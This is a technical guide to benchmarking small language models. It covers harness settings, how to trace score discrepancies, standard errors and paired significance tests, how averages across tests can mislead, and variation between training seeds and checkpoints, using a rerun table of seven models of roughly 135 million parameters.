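In version 0.4.12, the results should be within a few tenths of a point of Li's. HellaSwag is the most useful check because its raw and normalised scores are far apart. Pythia-1B is a better reference for a table that uses five OLMES examples. It scores 48.0% on HellaSwag and 68.9% on PIQA under OLMES.

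A fixed batch size is better for a comparison than the harness's automatic setting, which picks the largest batch that fits in memory and so will differ between models and cards. The repeat run in step six should use a different batch size, because running the same command twice on the same card may give identical results and make the noise look like zero. Li saved the outputs for each question but ran each model only once, so Li's rerun doesn't directly measure this noise.

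The settings should go in the same folder as the results. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of models that generate text by gradually filling in missing tokens, shows why. In three of its comparisons, the runs differed in batch size (1 against 32) as well as in the factor under study, so the researchers could not tell which caused the differences. Some of their saved files also lacked details of the software and number format.

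### Finding the cause when scores disagree

When two runs give different totals, the saved outputs usually show where they diverged. The first step is to take a question that only one run got right and compare the two prompts character by character. If the prompts match, the next step is to compare the tokens, including any start token, and if those match too, the log-probabilities. Tiny differences in the log-probabilities suggest rounding, and large ones suggest a difference in the backend, number format or model file. If the log-probabilities also match, the programs must be using different scoring rules or answer keys.

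Some patterns are recognisable from the totals:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One model is at chance on every test | Missing start token, wrong tokeniser or badly loaded parameters | Ask the model to continue an ordinary sentence |
| One model is at chance only when it answers with letters | It can't use the letter format | Run the cloze format |
| SmolLM2-135M gets about 35% on HellaSwag | Raw accuracy in place of normalised | The name of the score in the results file |
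| A good model is far below chance on one test | The answer key is off by one | Read a few questions with their marked answers |
| Every model differs from its published score on one test | Different prompt, number of examples or scoring rule | One complete prompt |
| A model gets worse as the number of examples rises | The prompt is too long and the software cuts it | Prompt lengths in tokens |
| Standard errors are much larger than expected | A limit on the number of questions is still on | The number of questions scored |
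| A few answers change between runs | Different batch size or graphics card | How close the top two options were |

An off-by-one error is easy to make here because Social IQA numbers its answers from 1 and Python counts from 0. The lighteval file therefore subtracts 1 from each answer number. Without that step, the program would mark the second option correct whenever the first was the right answer, and a better model would get a lower score.

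If a model can write a sensible sentence but scores at chance on every test, the fault is probably in the evaluation set-up. Such a model should score above chance on at least ARC-Easy and PIQA.

### Settings that should differ between models

Giving every model exactly the same input can be unfair. Gemma needs its start token, but another model may have been trained without one. A fair comparison keeps the visible question the same and gives each model its own tokeniser and the start token its developer used, if any.

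Number formats can cause a similar problem. Float16 can't store numbers above 65,504, and a model trained in bfloat16 may produce larger ones during its calculations, so running every model in float16 could break one of them. OLMES uses each model's default format. Small models are also practical to run in float32, which uses four bytes per number and has a wide range and more digits than either 16-bit format. In float32, a 135-million-parameter model takes up about 540 MB, and a 2-billion-parameter one about 8 GB. Rerunning in float32 is a good way to recheck two models whose bfloat16 scores are nearly equal.

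Exceptions need a limit, or each developer could ask for a favourite prompt. In OLMES, Gu and colleagues make no allowance for peculiarities such as a model that can answer only when the options have numbers instead of letters. A start token justifies an exception because it is part of the input the model was built to receive, but handling ordinary option labels is part of what the letter format tests. Any exception should normally be based on the model's documentation, and the person running the tests should settle it before seeing the scores and note it in the table.

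## Testing whether a difference in scores is real

Two equally good models will rarely get the same score, even with the same prompts, scoring rule and software. Li's rerun is a good table for learning to tell a real lead from luck. It put seven models with 111 to 162 million parameters through six tests in one version of lm-evaluation-harness, without worked examples:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA | WinoGrande | Average |
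|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 29.7% | 58.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% | 52.5% | 49.2 |
| SmolLM-135M | 28.8% | 56.1% | 42.7% | 37.6% | 68.2% | 52.7% | 47.7 |
| L20-Edu-135M | 28.7% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 61.5% | 50.8% | 41.5 |
| OPT-125M | 22.1% | 39.9% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 62.0% | 51.8% | 41.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 22.6% | 39.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% | 39.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 23.1% | 36.4% | 30.3% | 12.2% | 59.8% | 50.7% | 35.4 |
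| Cerebras-GPT-111M | 21.0% | 35.1% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 34.9 |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage without giving answer options, so guessing gets a score close to 0. The scores for ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA are length-normalised, and the other two columns show raw accuracy.

### The standard error of one score

A test contains only some of the questions its creators could have written. With another 1,172 questions of the same kind, L20-Edu-135M would probably get a slightly different score on ARC-Challenge. The standard error estimates how far a score typically is from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions:

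standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For L20-Edu-135M on HellaSwag, the standard error is √(0.324 × 0.676 / 10,042) = 0.0047, or about 0.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is about 1.4 times the standard error of one score when the two standard errors are similar. Two equally good models will differ by more than two standard errors of the gap only about 5% of the time, so two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a lead seriously.

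| Test | Questions | Standard error of L20-Edu-135M's score, in points | Gap equal to two standard errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

On WinoGrande, L20-Edu-135M's score of 50.8% can't be distinguished from guessing, since a program that picked at random would do at least as well more than a quarter of the time. The two SmolLM models score almost two standard errors above 50%, so they may have learned something useful for this test. But the best of the seven models scores only 3.7 points higher than the worst, which is less than the 4.0 points needed to tell two models apart in a single comparison.

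On ARC-Challenge, L20-Edu-135M got 336 questions right and SmolLM-135M, which trained on 46 times as many tokens, got 337. These scores don't show that the models are equally good at science questions, because the standard error of the gap is 1.9 percentage points. SmolLM-135M could easily be 3 points better, and the test would often fail to detect that.

Most readers take an ARC score as a measure of school science in general, and for them the full test of 1,172 questions is still a sample. Li notes that running every question removes the error that comes from testing on a subset, but this is true only for someone who cares about just those questions.

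In their study of pruning, Xu and colleagues use the same formula and print a difference in grey if it is smaller than the standard error of a single score. Marking doubtful differences is good practice, but this threshold is too low, because the scores of two equally good models with independent errors will differ by more than that about 48% of the time.

The reported standard errors also help in judging close results in the eight-test averages. They imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the gap between two averages, and 40% of the variance comes from OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions. SparseGPT 2:4 trails training from scratch by 0.4 points, which could easily be luck. FLAP's 1.4-point lead is more than two standard errors.

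### Comparing two models question by question

The formula for independent errors ignores useful information when both models answer the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, so a test that happens to include many easy questions raises both scores. This chance variation mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

A paired test uses only the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b − c will typically be about √(b + c). The test statistic is

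z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 2 or below −2 has roughly a 5% chance of occurring by luck. The standard error of the gap in accuracy is about √(b + c) / n. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

On HellaSwag, L20-Edu-135M got 3,254 questions right and OPT-125M got 3,173. The gap is 81 questions, or 0.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.66 points, so the lead is only 1.2 standard errors. For the paired test, suppose the models disagreed on 1,501 questions. The row and column totals here match the real scores, but the split is invented:

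| | OPT-125M right | OPT-125M wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **L20-Edu-135M right** | 2,463 | 791 |
| **L20-Edu-135M wrong** | 710 | 6,078 |

Then z = (791 − 710) / √1,501 = 2.1, and the standard error of the gap falls to 0.39 points. The same 81-question lead is now just past the usual threshold.

The result depends on how often the models disagree. With 2,001 disagreements, z would be 1.8. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,370 questions and z would be 1.2, the same as without pairing. Li saved every model's answers, so the actual disagreements can be counted.

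A one-question lead isn't statistically significant, even in a paired test. On ARC-Challenge, b − c is 1 for SmolLM-135M against L20-Edu-135M, so z can't be higher than 1, however rarely the two models disagree. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is better to calculate the exact coin-toss probability than to use the formula.

Testing every gap in the table means comparing 21 pairs of models on each of six tests, or 126 comparisons in all. If all seven models were equally good, about six of these comparisons would still pass a 5% threshold. The simplest protection is to decide beforehand which comparisons matter. Otherwise, dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons gives a safe but strict threshold.

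### The smallest gap a short test can detect

Running fewer questions saves time, and several methods are meant to pick a small set that ranks models as well as the full benchmark does. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest difference in full-benchmark scores at which such a set puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. They call this the smallest detectable gap.

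One study used published answers from 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. In each of 50 trials, it split the questions and the models at random, used one group of models to choose questions, and then checked whether those questions ranked the other models correctly. It compared four selection methods with random sampling, using between 10 and 1,000 questions.

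With 10 questions, no method of choosing questions could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. For models 2 points apart, the best method was right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time. Clever selection therefore helped most on very short tests, which can separate only models whose scores are far apart.

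The 90% figure seems higher than the standard error formula would predict. If two models scored around 35% and their errors were independent, 500 questions would rank them correctly only about three times in four. Pairing probably explains much of the difference. Many leaderboard models are also fine-tuned versions of the same few originals, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Comparing models from unrelated developers may take more than 500 questions.

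Yauney and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, whose scores are closer together. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs were too close to rank reliably. Comparisons between small models of the same size are likely to have the same problem. The study treats scores on the full benchmark as the true scores, although they have their own standard error.

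### Averaging the tests

L20-Edu-135M's average is 0.5 points higher than OPT-125M's (0.4150 against 0.4099). The standard error of an average over six tests is one-sixth of the square root of the sum of the six squared standard errors. This gives 0.43 points for L20-Edu-135M and, if the two models' errors are independent, 0.60 for the gap between them. Two equally good models would differ by 0.5 points or more, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

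The near-tie in the average hides three large differences:

| Test | L20-Edu-135M's lead over OPT-125M, in points | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +9.7 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | +6.6 | 1.8 |
| HellaSwag | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| LAMBADA | −12.5 | 0.9 |

L20-Edu-135M is clearly better at school science and OPT-125M at finishing passages. This fits L20-Edu-135M's training on educational web pages. Which model has the higher average depends on how much weight each skill gets:

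| How the average is formed | L20-Edu-135M's lead, in points | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| All six tests, equal weight | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| Without LAMBADA | +3.1 | 0.70 |
| Without ARC-Easy | −1.3 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande only | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| All six, corrected for chance | +1.2 | 1.01 |
| Every question, equal weight | −1.3 | 0.45 |

Leaving out LAMBADA gives L20-Edu-135M a lead of more than four standard errors, and counting every question equally gives OPT-125M a lead of almost three. Sampling error doesn't explain either lead. The two averages measure different mixtures of skills, and a smaller standard error can't show which mixture is right. For a table about commonsense, the row with HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande is the most suitable, and no model clearly leads in it.

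This also affects the two highest-scoring models in the table, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM-135M. SmolLM2-135M's average is 1.5 points higher, or about 2.5 standard errors, but well over half of that lead comes from LAMBADA. On the other five tests, the lead is 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.7.

When benchmarks are averaged with equal weight, the ones whose scores vary most across models have the most influence on the ranking. LAMBADA scores range over 31 points and WinoGrande scores over less than 4, so LAMBADA affects the order of the models far more.

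Correcting for chance gives PIQA and WinoGrande more weight, which increases the noise because both have fairly few questions. The corrected lead over OPT-125M is therefore larger but still only 1.2 standard errors.

Guessing inflates ratios of average scores, just as it inflates ratios of scores on single tests. Li reports that L20-Edu-135M's average is 87.1% of SmolLM-135M's and warns that this ratio is only descriptive. Correcting each test for chance lowers the ratio to about 66%.

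Combining raw and normalised scores is fair if every model gets the same rule on each test, but a model's average still depends on which score is used for each test. Judging by Bochkov's raw and normalised scores, using raw accuracy throughout would lower SmolLM2-135M's six-test average by about 0.6 points. A shift that large in only one of L20-Edu-135M and OPT-125M would be enough to reverse their order.

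Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, object to plain averages because they treat every question as equally valuable. In their model, a benchmark's designer chooses the weights and a developer then decides what to improve. For a single question, the best weight is

weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how easily training improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is the developer's dislike of risk. Noise lowers the weight, which makes sense, but someone still has to decide w. Haupt and colleagues base it on which work tasks people want AI to take over or help with. A table of small models could use a different standard, and readers can apply their own if it gives every test separately.

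### Training runs and checkpoints

The standard error over questions treats the model as fixed, which is right for choosing between two trained models to download. It isn't enough for judging whether L20-Edu-135M's training recipe is better than OPT-125M's, because repeating either recipe would produce a different model.

Training starts from random parameter values and usually processes the text in random order. A number called the seed determines these choices. Changing the seed gives a new run of the same recipe, but few developers have the resources for many runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of training spread across several machines, uses one seed per configuration and puts the saved compute into finding good training settings. Li also ran each stage once.

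Most measurements for models of this size are of loss, the average prediction error on text. Two 142-million-parameter runs in *on'ona* (2026) ended 0.008 apart, at 2.8777 and 2.8693. *SPICE* cites a study of 134-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation across four seeds was at most 0.011.

These numbers are small, but so are many claimed improvements. Gangavarapu and colleagues report that Muir's loss is 0.018 to 0.020 lower than the rival design GDN-2's. If loss varied across runs with a standard deviation of 0.011, two runs of the same design would typically differ by about 0.016 by chance. Muir's advantage at a single model size would therefore be weak evidence, but the advantage is similar at all four sizes, which makes chance a poor explanation.

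Loss doesn't convert neatly into benchmark accuracy, but *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measures accuracy directly. Three runs of the same baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on its downstream tests. That 0.5-point range is as large as L20-Edu-135M's lead over OPT-125M. The models and tests are different, so the range is only a rough guide to how much the score of a second L20-Edu-135M run would differ from the first.

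Scores on individual tests vary more between training runs than the average across tests does. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to the 90% point, then finished training it three times on different text. CommonsenseQA scores ranged from 63.1% to 64.8% and ARC-Easy scores from 73.8% to 75.1%, while the ten-test average stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%. The three runs shared most of their training, so complete reruns would probably vary more.

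For *PolyPythias*, a public set of complete reruns of small models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had also jumped suddenly during training. A developer with only one run may not know whether it is typical.

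Two runs can have similar total scores but answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when their answers are identical. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options and chance agreement of 25%, this would mean that two runs chose the same option on only about 62% of questions.

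HellaSwag scores can stay stable between seeds even when results on individual questions vary, because changes in opposite directions cancel out over 10,042 questions. This helps reconcile two findings. Haupt and colleagues used the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias and found that results on individual questions in HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied more between seeds than those in the other tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that HellaSwag scores were relatively stable, while accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly. In the second study, accuracy still varied substantially when the text order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed.

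The score also depends on when training stops. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. That is about 20 questions, more than the 12 that separate SmolLM2-135M from L20-Edu-135M. Small models can also get worse late in training. In PolyPythias, accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M may therefore rank low in Li's table partly because its score comes from the final checkpoint.

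### Using checkpoint noise to judge a lead

Heineman and colleagues' *Signal and Noise* describes a way to estimate some of this variation with little compute. The full study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. To compare sources of noise, the researchers trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with the training text in different orders, then tested checkpoints from every run.

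Benchmarks with noisy scores in the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Across the benchmarks, noise in the last few checkpoints explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting values and 86% of the variation in noise from text order. Someone with a single run can therefore use its last checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are unstable. However, this doesn't prove that checkpoint noise is as large as the noise between full runs.

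A test's signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread in scores between models (signal) with the variation between checkpoints (noise). This ratio explained about 63% of the differences between tests in how well small models predicted the ranking of larger ones. Signal or noise alone predicted much less. A small standard error over questions isn't enough to make a test reliable, because scores can still swing between checkpoints, as they do on BoolQ.

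Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints removes some of this noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the small and large models, scoring in bits per byte, the 30-test average ranked 71.3% of pairs the same way at both sizes, up from 68.9%. The benefit on single tests was smaller and less consistent. Agreement on HellaSwag rose from 92.4% to 94.0%, but agreement on Social IQA fell from 79.9% to 79.0%. Averaging is most useful for comparing training recipes. Someone who downloads a model gets one checkpoint, so the table should give that checkpoint's score as well.

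### Choosing a release by the score in the table

The six candidates from which Li chose L20-Edu-135M, by their average on these same tests, were the base model, the instruction-trained model and four blends of the two:

| Share of instruction-trained parameters | Six-test average |
|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 41.407 |
| 25% | 41.384 |
| 50% | 41.465 |
| 75% | 41.332 |
| 87.5% (released) | 41.497 |
| 100% | 41.374 |

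If blending had a real and gradual effect, the candidates on either side of the winner should also do well. But the 75% blend has the lowest score of all and the fully instruction-trained model scores below the base, so the pattern looks like noise. The winner beats the base by 0.09 points, a gap that only seven more correct answers on WinoGrande would produce.

If six candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score overstates that candidate's true performance by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. The six averages have a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so the inflation here is probably no more than about 0.08 points. Li acknowledges this bias and doesn't claim that the gain is significant. The bias can't explain the whole lead over OPT-125M, because the base model is also ahead of it, by 0.4 points.

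With 100 equally good candidates and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best would look about one point better than it is.

The remedy is to choose which version to release using one set of questions and report its score on another. A developer could split each test in half at random, or choose the version using tests that aren't in the table. Splitting makes the standard error of the reported score about 1.4 times as large, so using other tests is better if suitable ones exist.

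### What to publish beside the table

A reader should be able to check each claimed lead without rerunning the models. The following details are enough for most purposes:

- the exact model revision, whether it is a base or instruction-trained model, its total and non-embedding parameters, and its training tokens
- the harness and task versions, dataset revisions, number format and full command
- one complete prompt for each test, the number of worked examples, and the scoring rule
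- the number of questions, chance level, score and standard error for each test, with both raw and normalised accuracy where they differ
- the result of a paired test for every lead mentioned in the text, including b and c, and the total number of comparisons made
- the formula for any average, when the developer chose it, and the average with each test left out
- the number of training runs and the spread between them, or a plain statement that there was only one
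- the scores of the last few checkpoints, if they are available
- the number of candidates tried, and which questions the developer used to choose the released one
- the answers and log-probabilities for every question

A short note next to a close result can list the most important of these. For the two models in the middle of Li's table, the note could read: "L20-Edu-135M 41.5, OPT-125M 41.0; difference 0.5, unpaired standard error 0.6; order reverses without ARC-Easy; L20-Edu-135M trained once and chosen from six candidates on these tests."
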